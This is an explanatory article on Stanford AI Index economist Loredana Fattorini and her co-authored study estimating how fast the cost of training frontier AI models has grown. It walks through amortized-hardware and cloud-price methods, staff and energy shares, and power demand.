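# Loredana Fattorini and the rising cost of training frontier AI models

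## Loredana Fattorini and her work on the AI Index

Loredana Fattorini is an economist at Stanford University and the research manager of the AI Index, an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence. She also co-wrote *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024, revised 2025), which found that the cost of training the most powerful AI models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year since 2016. Her co-authors include Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and the hardware behind them. No known source describes her individual contribution to the paper.

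According to her Stanford University profile, Loredana Fattorini studied economics in Pisa and took a doctorate at the IMT School for Advanced Studies Lucca in 2018. Her doctoral research was empirical and covered industrial organization (how firms compete and how markets take shape) and international trade. Before Stanford, she was a visiting researcher at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, where she worked on the competitiveness of European firms. She also worked as a data analyst for a start-up that ran online sales for Europe's largest food retail cooperative.

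That profile still gives her title as research associate. Her newer title, research manager, appears on her page at the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Stanford HAI's *Loredana Fattorini*, and in the Index's ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The report lists her second of 23 authors, after Sha Sajadieh, who leads the Index, and she is one of five people credited in all nine chapters. The credits don't distinguish between data, analysis, advice and commentary, so they show the breadth of her involvement but little about what she did.

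Fattorini is the first author of one paper, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, which explains the method behind an interactive tool for comparing the AI ecosystems of 36 countries. The tool groups its indicators into pillars, and users can customize the comparison or follow a country over time. No talk or interview in her own name has turned up, so her known public positions come from texts she co-wrote.

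The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). HAI describes the Index as independent and stresses the need for neutral measurement in a field where organizations with a stake in the technology supply much of the data. The Index's steering committee is mostly academic but has members from Anthropic, Google and Salesforce.

### Training runs, compute and frontier models

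A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the parameters slightly. Developers try many smaller runs before the "final" run, which produces the released model.

Final training runs have become longer. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, trained in five or six days, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 90 days and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra about 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

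Days are a poor measure of size, though, because computers differ so much in speed. The usual measure is compute: the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Compute rises with the complexity of the model and with the amount of training data. AlexNet took about 470 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is a quadrillion operations), the original Transformer of 2017 about 7,400, and OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024 about 38 billion. From AlexNet to GPT-4o that is a factor of roughly 80 million. (A footnote in the 2025 edition defines a petaFLOP as a rate per second, but these training figures are totals.)

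Accelerator chips do this arithmetic. They are processors built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and a large run needs thousands of them working together. The chips draw their data from fast memory and constantly exchange results during training over a network of fiber-optic cables. An estimate of a training run's cost has to include the chips, the memory and the network.

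The study Fattorini co-wrote defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive models known at the time of its release, regardless of how well it performs. The threshold rises over time, so a model that qualified in 2020 would be far outside the top ten today.

### A hand-picked list

The Index uses Epoch AI's broader category of notable models. Epoch's staff pick these models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. By early 2025, their database held about 900 models going back to the 1950s. The Index team bases its charts on a snapshot of the database from a stated date. The two organizations also measured inference prices together and are trying to improve the coverage of countries that get less attention.

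Developers often don't publish how much compute they used to train a model, so Epoch estimates it from the hardware and how the developer used it, or by calculating the number of operations from the model's architecture and training data. When neither is possible, Epoch's researchers estimate compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. This method is the weakest because two models can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute.

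The list does not include every model, according to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the counts for past years change. In the 2025 edition, the charts of how developers released their models showed 61 notable models for 2024, down 42% from the year before. The same charts in the 2026 edition show 98 for 2024, a drop of 18%. Much of the decline in the earlier charts was due to models that Epoch had not yet listed.

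This affects the best-known series the Index draws from the list, the share of notable models that come from industry. Universities led until 2014. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models, or 91.6%, and universities produced one. Five more came from collaborations between the two, and two from elsewhere. The 2025 edition put industry's share for 2024 at 90.2% and counted no academic models. It cautioned that the zero meant only that Epoch had not identified any, and that academic work often takes years to gather the citations that would make it notable. If so, the first figure for any year will somewhat overstate industry's share.

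But late additions could hardly erase companies' majority. Even if Epoch added another 37 models for 2025, as it did for 2024, and all of them came from universities, companies would still have about two-thirds of the models.

Universities accounted for 84.9% of AI publications in computer science in 2023, and for 42 of that year's 100 most-cited, compared with 7 from industry. But they have mostly stopped building leading models because, according to Stanford HAI, such models now require data, computing power and money that academia does not have.

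### How fast compute is growing

The 2025 edition gives Epoch's estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, or grows a little more than fivefold a year. The AlexNet and GPT-4o figures above roughly agree with this. They differ by a factor of 80 million, which is about 26 doublings in not quite twelve years, or one every five months or so. The trend has held up since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 5, 2026 version) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

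The ten largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year in the rest of the world since 2018.

The Index's compute figures cover only the final training run, which is an important limit for a study of costs. They exclude the earlier test runs, whose cumulative cost quickly becomes significant, according to Stanford HAI. A developer's total compute use is therefore larger than the charts show, and it could be growing at a different rate.

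The 2026 edition adds a series on supply, which estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This unit counts every chip as a multiple or fraction of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator. The figures are less certain than they look. Stanford HAI explains that they come from revenue data, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, and that coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for the other chip designers. The last quarter also looks incomplete, because the total rises by only about half a million units, after 3.9 million in the quarter before.

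Growth has probably slowed since then. In a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li put the growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

World capacity and training compute are easy to confuse because both are called compute. Capacity is the stock of chips available for all uses, including answering users' queries, while training compute is the amount of computation a single run uses. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows about threefold or less, those runs must be using a rising share of the stock, running for longer, or getting more computation out of each chip. Their share of the stock and their length cannot keep increasing indefinitely.

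### Cheaper to use, dearer to build

Unlike the figures covered so far, the inference prices in the Index's third series have fallen steeply. Inference is the running of a trained model, and its price is what a user pays to query it, usually in dollars per million tokens (pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). To separate changes in price from changes in quality, the Index team and Epoch picked a benchmark score and looked for the cheapest model that reached it at each date. The price is a weighted average that counts input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens.

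GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The price of using a model at that level fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest such model was Google's small Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B. Stanford HAI describes this as a more than 280-fold reduction in approximately 1.5 years. The factor is right, but the two dates are 23 months apart. A 286-fold fall is about 19-fold a year over 23 months, compared with about 43-fold a year over 18 months.

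Prices for other levels of ability fell at different rates. Using a model that scored above 50% on GPQA, a much harder set of science questions, cost $15 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. The Index also repeats Epoch AI's finding that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The top of that range calls for some caution, since Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* says that the fastest falls were all recent and that it was unclear whether they would persist.

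Epoch's newer estimate is of a considerably slower fall in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate an average fall of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They priced answers instead of tokens, which is the better measure for recent models. Many of these models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low.

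Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. It drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when the level is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those rates, it averages about 19-fold a year, the same as the Index's GPT-3.5 series over its 23 months. The match is partly luck, because the benchmarks and units differ, but it suggests that the 19-fold and 13-fold rates are compatible. The Index followed one level of performance through its early years, when prices fall fastest, while Roodman and Bye averaged over newer and older levels.

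*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with the price of a given level of performance falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. All of these figures are for prices, which are not the same as what it costs a company to serve the model. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a given level of performance can charge a premium until competition removes it. In a comment on their article, Nils H. Lehr raised the opposite worry, that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, in which case part of the fall in prices is subsidy.

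The price of a fixed level of AI ability has collapsed while the cost of training the best model keeps rising, mostly because the two series measure different things. The price series holds ability constant, so every improvement appears as a saving. The training series follows the largest models of the time, and developers have used the improvements to build bigger ones. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a developer could repeat last year's run for about two-thirds of the money, but using five times the compute would cost roughly 3.4 times as much. That is close to Epoch's own estimate that training costs grow 3.5 times a year.

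Smaller models explain much of the rest. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer operations per token, and developers can now match earlier performance with much smaller models. The 2026 edition gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Developers sometimes also spend more on training to make inference cheaper, by training a model well past the usual point of diminishing returns so that it needs less compute to run.

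Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also distinguishes between training, which a developer pays for once and can spread over all its users, and inference, which costs something for every query. With enough users, a developer can spend much more on training and still charge less per query.

The best models are still expensive to use. In February 2025 OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 cost $2.19. Reasoning models like these also do better the longer they run, so users can usually get a better answer by spending more. In a talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier said that a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, while those who spend more get the best results.

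## Estimating the cost of a training run from hardware and rental prices

Developers rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware. An early attempt, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), combined estimates of training compute with data on how much computing a dollar of GPU spending buys. For 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, the estimated cost roughly tripled each year, though the true costs could be several times larger or smaller.

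The AI Index began publishing its own cost estimates in 2023 and worked with Epoch to improve them a year later. For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), the Epoch team selected 138 models with above-median training compute for their time. They found enough information to estimate training costs for 48 of them from cloud rental prices for chips. The report credits Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman with leading this work, and its appendix announces a follow-up with more models and more hardware prices. A grant from the Index supported the follow-up, which became the paper Fattorini co-wrote.

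In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) narrowed the list to frontier models and gathered 142 prices (52 purchase and 90 rental) for 24 kinds of chip.

The first version of the paper, from May 2024, has five authors (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini, Nestor Maslej and David Owen) and covers 45 frontier models. The revision of February 2025 adds Tamay Besiroglu as an author and covers 41. Both put the growth in training cost at 2.4 times a year, but the first gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 and the revision a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The revised estimate is only slightly more precise, because part of the narrowing comes from the lower confidence level. At 90%, the first version's interval would have been roughly 2.0 to 3.0.

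### The value a run uses up

A developer that buys a cluster of chips still owns it when training ends. Fattorini and her co-authors therefore prefer to count only the value that the hardware loses during the run, called the amortized cost, and then add the cost of energy.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 chips that cost $15,000 each and are one year old at the start. The authors found that Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, cost $15,000 in 2020.

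The calculation starts with the price of a chip once it is installed. A GPU needs a server around it, with ordinary processors, memory and links to the other GPUs, and the servers need a network between them:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

The server factor is the price of a complete Nvidia server, which holds eight GPUs, divided by the price of eight GPUs alone. It was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. Fattorini and her co-authors used the average, about 1.64, for other chips. That average is based on only three chips, and a cost breakdown for a server with the newer H100 implies a ratio of about 1.4.

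The network factor comes from Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster, where connecting the servers accounts for about 19% of the total cost. The other 81% goes to the chips and servers themselves, so the authors multiplied the cost of the chips and servers by 1/0.81, or about 1.23. They assumed the same factor holds for Google's TPU clusters, but were quite unsure of this.

In the example, $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 comes to about $30,600 per installed chip.

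The chips then lose value. The authors ignored breakdowns, because Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty. What makes a working chip lose value is that newer ones do more for the same money. The authors therefore set depreciation equal to the historical improvement in GPU performance per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

value at start = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

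This reduces a chip's value by about 28% a year, so the one-year-old chip in the example is worth about $22,200 when training begins. A chip's age is counted from the date it became available, regardless of when the developer bought it. For GPUs, the researchers allowed 90 days between the start of sales and delivery. They rarely knew when training had begun, so they usually counted back from the publication date, allowing 60 days for evaluating the model and writing the paper.

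The final step depends on how much the run uses the chips:

amortized cost = value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

When the run starts, the chips are losing value at a yearly rate of about 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10), and a year has 8,760 hours. The example run takes 25,000 × 90 × 24 = 54 million chip-hours, which gives an amortized cost of about $44 million.

This formula is a straight-line approximation. The exact exponential version gives about $42 million, because the chips lose fewer dollars per day as their value falls. The authors accepted the small error because the approximation needs only the total chip-hours. They could often estimate that total without knowing the number of chips or the length of the run by dividing the training compute by the speed the hardware achieved.

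Buying the whole cluster would cost about $766 million, so the estimate assigns less than 6% of the purchase price to the run. It also excludes the value the chips lost in their first year. That makes sense if the developer was using them for other work, but it understates the run's cost if they were unused.

Energy is a separate calculation:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average load × data center overhead × chip-hours

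The rated power includes each chip's share of its server. Fattorini and her coauthors estimated that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average during training, and TPUs 43%. Overhead for cooling and power distribution adds 10% in the data centers of the largest technology companies and 25% elsewhere. At an assumed 0.8 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example run uses roughly $3 million of electricity, which brings its total cost to about $47 million.

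The estimates leave out the data center building, the acquisition of training data, and interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware, so in these respects they are too low.

### The price of renting instead

The cloud-price method is much simpler:

cloud-price cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Choosing the right price takes most of the effort. The Epoch team collected old price lists from archived copies of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud websites. They matched each model with the provider its developer was most likely to use, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and took the price nearest the date the developer would have arranged the hardware. If they found no price at that provider for the chip used to train the model, they used the closest substitute.

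Cloud companies charge less per hour to customers who commit for longer. The team used the three-year rate, even for runs that lasted a few weeks, because it seemed closest to what a large developer would pay. They had asked several providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the published ones.

Renting looks more expensive than owning. The paper's cloud estimate for BLOOM, an openly released language model, works out to about $1.71 per A100-hour. At that rate, the example run would cost about $92 million, roughly twice its amortized cost. Cloud-price estimates for frontier models are also about twice the amortized estimates on average.

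In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a short summary of the study, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain that many developers train on hardware they own, while others have private agreements with a cloud company. Neither group pays the public rate, so Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized method for frontier models wherever the data allow it. The rental method is still useful for some models whose hardware has no known purchase price, and as a check on the trend. By that method, costs grew 2.6 times a year in the first version of the paper, close to the 2.4 from the amortized method.

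The AI Index has continued to use cloud prices for its own charts. This is why the 2025 edition lists GPT-4's training cost as $79 million, while the paper it cites for its method gives $40 million.

### Why GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra change places

Two of the best-known models swap places in the ranking depending on the method. The table also includes two smaller models whose developers published cost information.

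| Model | Amortized hardware and energy | Cloud price | Cost from developers' information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | $79 million | over $100 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $30 million | $192 million | none |
| OPT-175B | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.98 million |
| BLOOM-176B | $0.8 million | $1.99 million | about $1.2 million |

GPT-4 cost more to train than Gemini Ultra by the amortized method, but at cloud prices Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's low amortized cost is surprising because it used more compute. Cottier and colleagues give two reasons for the low figure.

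Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, which it rents out but never sells, so they have no market price. The rental price includes a margin that Google charges its cloud customers but does not pay itself. Fattorini and her coauthors made a low and a high estimate of what a TPU v4, the version they assigned to Gemini Ultra, is worth. The low estimate, about $2,200, is the estimated manufacturing cost of an H100, adjusted for the TPU's lower performance and earlier date. The high estimate, about $12,100, is what a GPU with the same performance would have sold for. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,000, which is a third of the price of an A100.

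The other reason is the age of the chips. Google announced the TPU v4 about two years before it trained Gemini Ultra, and under the authors' formula the chips had lost about half their value by then.

The amortized ranking is fragile, though, because it depends on the uncertain value of the TPU v4. The low and high values differ by a factor of more than five, and their geometric mean isn't based on a sale price. If the chip were worth about $7,000, the two models would cost the same. At the full $12,100, Gemini Ultra would cost about $70 million, much more than GPT-4. The cloud-price ranking is weak for a different reason, because it assumes Google pays the retail price for its own product. The figures are better evidence that Google gets its computing cheaply than that one model cost more to train than the other.

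### How far off the estimates may be

To estimate how wrong a single estimate could be, Fattorini and her co-authors assigned a range to each input and repeatedly recalculated the cost using random values from those ranges. For models trained on GPUs, 90% of the results fell between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate, compared with 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. The largest sources of error were the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours.

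By these ranges, GPT-4 could have cost from $12 million to $160 million and Gemini Ultra from $6 million to $150 million, so the amortized estimates don't show which cost more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the cost of GPT-4 at over $100 million, according to Stanford HAI. This is within the range but far above the central estimate. Altman may have been counting experiments and staff as well as the final run.

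Only two models had independent cost information to compare with the estimates in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. One was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its developers recorded 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate was 25% too low and the amortized estimate 65% too low. The paper suggests that the cluster cost more per hour than the number of GPUs implies, or that the figure in the developers' log was approximate. An hourly rate for a cluster also resembles a rental price, which would favor the cloud method.

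BLOOM slightly supports the amortized estimate instead. The project had about €3 million for the final run and the experiments together, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy. If it also used 37% of the money, it cost about $1.2 million, which is between the two estimates and somewhat closer to the amortized one. But energy use is only a rough guide to how the money was divided. BLOOM's developers also put the computing for the whole project at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud services, and 37% of that is $0.7 million to $1.9 million. Both estimates fall within or just outside that range.

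These checks suggest that the estimates have the right order of magnitude, and that the amortized method may underestimate costs. They don't test the TPU valuations, because both models were trained on A100s. Both models also cost a small fraction of what GPT-4 did.

The leading companies are unlikely to provide better checks on these estimates. Stanford HAI noted in the 2025 edition of its AI Index that Llama 3.1-405B was one of the few 2024 models whose training cost Epoch could estimate. By the 2026 edition, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing the training time and dataset size of several of their largest models. The chip-hours for such models have to be calculated from an estimate of training compute, and the errors in that estimate carry over into the cost estimate.

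### Why the growth rate is firmer

The estimated growth rate is much more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model. It is the slope of a line through 41 cost estimates on a logarithmic scale, and most errors don't change the slope. For example, if the network factor is 20% too high, all the hardware costs are 20% too high and the slope stays the same. Errors that vary from model to model partly cancel out. The growth in cost also mostly follows the growth in compute, which researchers have documented well.

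Cottier and colleagues tested their estimate of cost growth by changing their assumptions. The growth rate was similar when they took the top 3, 5 or 20 models instead of the top 10. It fell noticeably only when they chose models by their distance above the long-term compute trend, because that rule leaves out many of the early, cheap models.

Changing the depreciation rate had little effect on the costs. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered them by 15% on average, and a rate of 0.18 raised them by 10%. Faster depreciation makes the chips worth less when training starts, but the run then uses up a larger share of their remaining value, so the two effects partly offset each other. In the example run, going from 0.14 to 0.18 cuts the starting value from $22,200 to about $20,200 per chip but raises the amortized cost from $44 million to about $52 million. The growth rate of costs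 didn't change significantly in either case, or at an extreme depreciation rate of 0.3. The 49% yearly improvement that Epoch AI reports for recent chips equals 0.17 orders of magnitude, which is between 0.10 and 0.18.

Different assumptions about delivery and training dates moved the costs by between −4% and +10% and left the growth rate where it was.

Leaving out the TPU-based models raises the estimated growth to about 3 times a year. In the first version of the paper, this change was statistically significant, whereas the difference between the amortized and cloud-price methods was not. The likely cause is how the paper values TPUs. It uses about $5,000 per chip for every generation from 2015 to 2021, while the prices it lists for Nvidia's leading chips rose from $5,699 for the P100 in 2016 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. If the cost of a TPU to Google rose too, the data understate the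 cost of the later Google models, and the growth estimate of 2.4 times a year is too low.

Small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Growth of 2.4 times a year multiplies the cost by about 1,100 over eight years, compared with about 6,600 at 3 times a year.

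## How the cost divides between hardware, staff and energy

Cottier and colleagues published two cost breakdowns that are easy to confuse. One covers only the final training run and is averaged across frontier models. The other covers the whole development of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), including experiments and pay for research and development staff.

| Component | Final run, average of frontier models | Whole development, range across four models |
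|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | 23–31% (calculated below) |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
| Networking | 17% | 9–13% |
| All hardware | 90% | 47–64% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| R&D staff | not counted | 29–49% |

The 15–22% for servers and 9–13% for networking in the paper's abstract are shares of development cost, though they could be mistaken for shares of a training run's cost. In the final run, hardware accounts for 90% of the cost, including 29 percentage points for servers and 17 for networking. The first version of the study put hardware at 47–67% of development cost, and dividing that range in the same proportions gives the abstract's figures. The revision lowered the top of the hardware range to 64%, which would lower the top figures to 21% for servers and 12% for networking, so the abstract apparently still has the old ones. With the revised range, the same calculation puts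 chips at 23–31% of development cost.

The split within hardware mostly restates the server and network factors used to estimate hardware costs, so it is less informative than it seems. The energy share is more specific because it depends on which chips a developer used and for how long.

Both breakdowns also leave out maintenance and the people who run the data centers, in addition to the buildings and training data already mentioned. Including these costs would lower every share in the table. Data may be a growing expense, because Stanford HAI reports that developers are increasingly turning to proprietary sources. It also reports that The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training.

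### From one run to a whole project

To get from the final run to the full cost of development, Cottier and colleagues scaled up the computing and added the staff:

development cost = (amortized hardware + energy for the final run) × compute ratio + staff cost

The compute ratio is the total compute used on a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, divided by the compute of the final run. The authors put it between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They had four pieces of evidence:

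- OpenAI trained smaller versions of GPT-3, which took about 14% as much compute as the main run. This gives a minimum ratio of 1.14, and the true figure is almost certainly higher because it leaves out failures and other experiments.
- Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, which makes the total about 2.7 times the final run.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
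- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one estimate found one unit of experimentation for every two of training, where "training" included some retraining and tuning.

The upper limit of 4 is based on a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run. For GPT-4, multiplying the final run's $40 million cost by 2.2 gives $88 million, close to the paper's figure of roughly $90 million for hardware over the whole project.

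The staff estimate has more steps:

staff cost = contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

Fattorini and her colleagues counted the contributors named in each model's paper. For three of the four models, they assumed that each person spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the project, with a median of 20%. They took salary figures from two websites, using one for Google's software engineers and the other for AI staff across companies. Including taxes, benefits and company shares, a full-time employee cost a median of $330,000 a year, with a range of $210,000 to $690,000. At the median values, GPT-4's 284 contributors amount to about 57 full-time employees, who cost $19 million for each year of development.

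### How much weight the staff share can bear

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors rose 11-fold, from 25 to 284, and the cost of hardware rose 22-fold, from $4 million to $90 million. The staff share of the total cost changed little, so the cost per contributor must have roughly doubled. The assumptions about pay and working time were the same for both models, so the increase presumably comes from a longer development period. Cottier and colleagues warn against extrapolating the staff share to future models from so little data.

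*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year, more slowly than the 2.4 times a year for training costs. Longer training runs, one of the paper's two explanations, are enough to account for the gap. Runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, so each uses up more of the value of its hardware. The paper also attributes part of the gap to staff costs, which it describes as an increasing fraction of the total, citing Cottier and colleagues. But Cottier and colleagues' study did not find an increase, and the 2.4 figure excludes staff costs.

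Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share of the four models, at 49%, which the authors consider unusually high. Google kept hardware costs low by using its own chips, and the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors. For this model, the authors assumed working times based on role, with a median of about 1% for the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors", and thought the result might still be too high. But those 428 people add up to only about four full-time employees, so a large overcount would have to come from the other 513.

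Equity affects the cost split more than the list of names does. Without equity, the staff share falls to 19–33% and hardware rises to 61–76%. Estimates of yearly equity range from $35,000 to $490,000 per person, while those for base salary range only from $140,000 to $160,000. Shares in a young private company are also hard to value, and the pay data weren't specific to OpenAI, Meta or Google DeepMind. "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" describes its figures as especially unreliable for OpenAI's early years.

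Pay at the leading companies is now much higher than the study assumed. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported that each worker cost the company $107,000 per month. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, about four times the study's median, though the figure covers all of Anthropic's employees, not only researchers.

### Final runs are a small part of research spending

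Company accounts have provided better evidence on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The developers were OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

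| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024–Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai (H2 2024–H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All three multiples are above the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used, but none is precise. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. It also assumed that a reported $1 billion in research compute was half of a $2 billion expense spread over two years. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that model's family lowers the share to about 12%, close to the other two.

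The study's ratio covers the work on a single model, while the ratio based on a company's yearly R&D spending also includes basic research, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. A ratio of 2.2 may still be reasonable for GPT-4, but multiplying the cost of a developer's final runs by 2.2 would greatly understate its R&D spending.

The study's ratio may also be too low because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Denain and Wu attribute this to failed jobs, debugging and waiting time, which mean that the same number of operations takes more chip-hours in an experiment. Cottier and colleagues took part of their evidence from counts of operations but applied the ratio to chip-hours, which would understate the cost of experiments.

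*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024. If all the training money had gone to final runs, total compute spending would have been only 1.3 times their cost. But the final runs of released models cost about $500 million out of a training budget of $3 billion, so most of that budget must have gone to something else, and the reported split is not evidence of such a low ratio.

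Records from a much smaller project suggest that no single multiplier will work well. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analyzes the developer's own logs for Moshi, a speech model, and finds that some parts of the model took negligible compute in final training but could still require significant compute for research. Excluding runs for the language model, 42% of runs took less than one GPU-day. These used hardly any of the compute, and larger runs accounted for most of the compute spent on experiments.

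### Compute still costs more than staff

Newer accounts support the study's finding that developers spend more on computing than on people. Epoch AI has broken down total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to a summary by Awesome Capital (2026), compute, including that used to serve users, made up 57–70% of the total at each company. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on compute in 2025, which leaves at most 30% for staff.

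Anthropic's more recent figures show the same pattern. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent 48 cents of every dollar of its $11.6 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion. If staff cost $1.7 billion a quarter, they would account for 23% of combined staff and compute costs in the second quarter and about 15% in the third.

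These shares are below the study's 29–49%, but they don't show that the staff share has fallen. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of answering users' queries, which isn't a development cost. The company also gets much of its computing from cloud providers, and rental prices are about twice the amortized cost on average. Doubling the cost of compute in the study's breakdown would lower the staff share to 17–32%, even with the same number of people and the same pay.

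A real decline is plausible. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of R&D spending, on the reasoning that it should rise as AI systems take over work from human researchers. Companies could easily calculate this share from their internal accounts, but outsiders can't yet track it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that available estimates of R&D compute spending don't yet cover changes over time. The training cost study's percentages are therefore best read as estimates for four models released between 2020 and 2023.

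### A small energy bill and a large demand for power

Energy is a small part of the cost because AI chips are so expensive. In the example run used earlier to explain amortized cost, each chip uses about $460 of electricity and loses roughly $7,000 in value over a year of continuous training. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of the run by only about 6%.

Besides paying for energy by the kilowatt-hour, a developer needs a power supply that can meet a cluster's full demand whenever the chips are running. Cottier and colleagues warn that regulatory and logistical hurdles to securing this supply could hold back frontier development. They estimated the required capacity from the total rated power of the chips and servers, plus the data center's overhead for cooling and power distribution. The example run's 25,000 chips would need about 22 megawatts.

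Gemini Ultra needed the most power of any model in the study, around 35 megawatts. Fattorini and her co-authors found that the power required for frontier training runs had grown by a factor of 2.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.6. If that growth continued, the most power-intensive run would reach one gigawatt in 2028. The ten largest power plants in the United States have capacities of 3 to 7 gigawatts, so a single training run would need a substantial part of one plant's output.

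The next generation of models stayed close to this trend. Stanford HAI reports that the most compute-intensive models in its data, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, required more than 100 megawatts. If power had grown 2.2 times a year from Gemini Ultra's announcement in December 2023, it would have reached 90 to 100 megawatts by early 2025, when those two models appeared. Many developers of newer models haven't disclosed enough to extend the comparison.

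More efficient chips have slowed the growth in power use but not stopped it. Leading chips now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, but the compute used for training has grown much faster. By the end of 2025, the world's AI data centers had a total power capacity of about 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. The chips accounted for 11.8 gigawatts, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment. A one-gigawatt training run would take about 3% of the total capacity.

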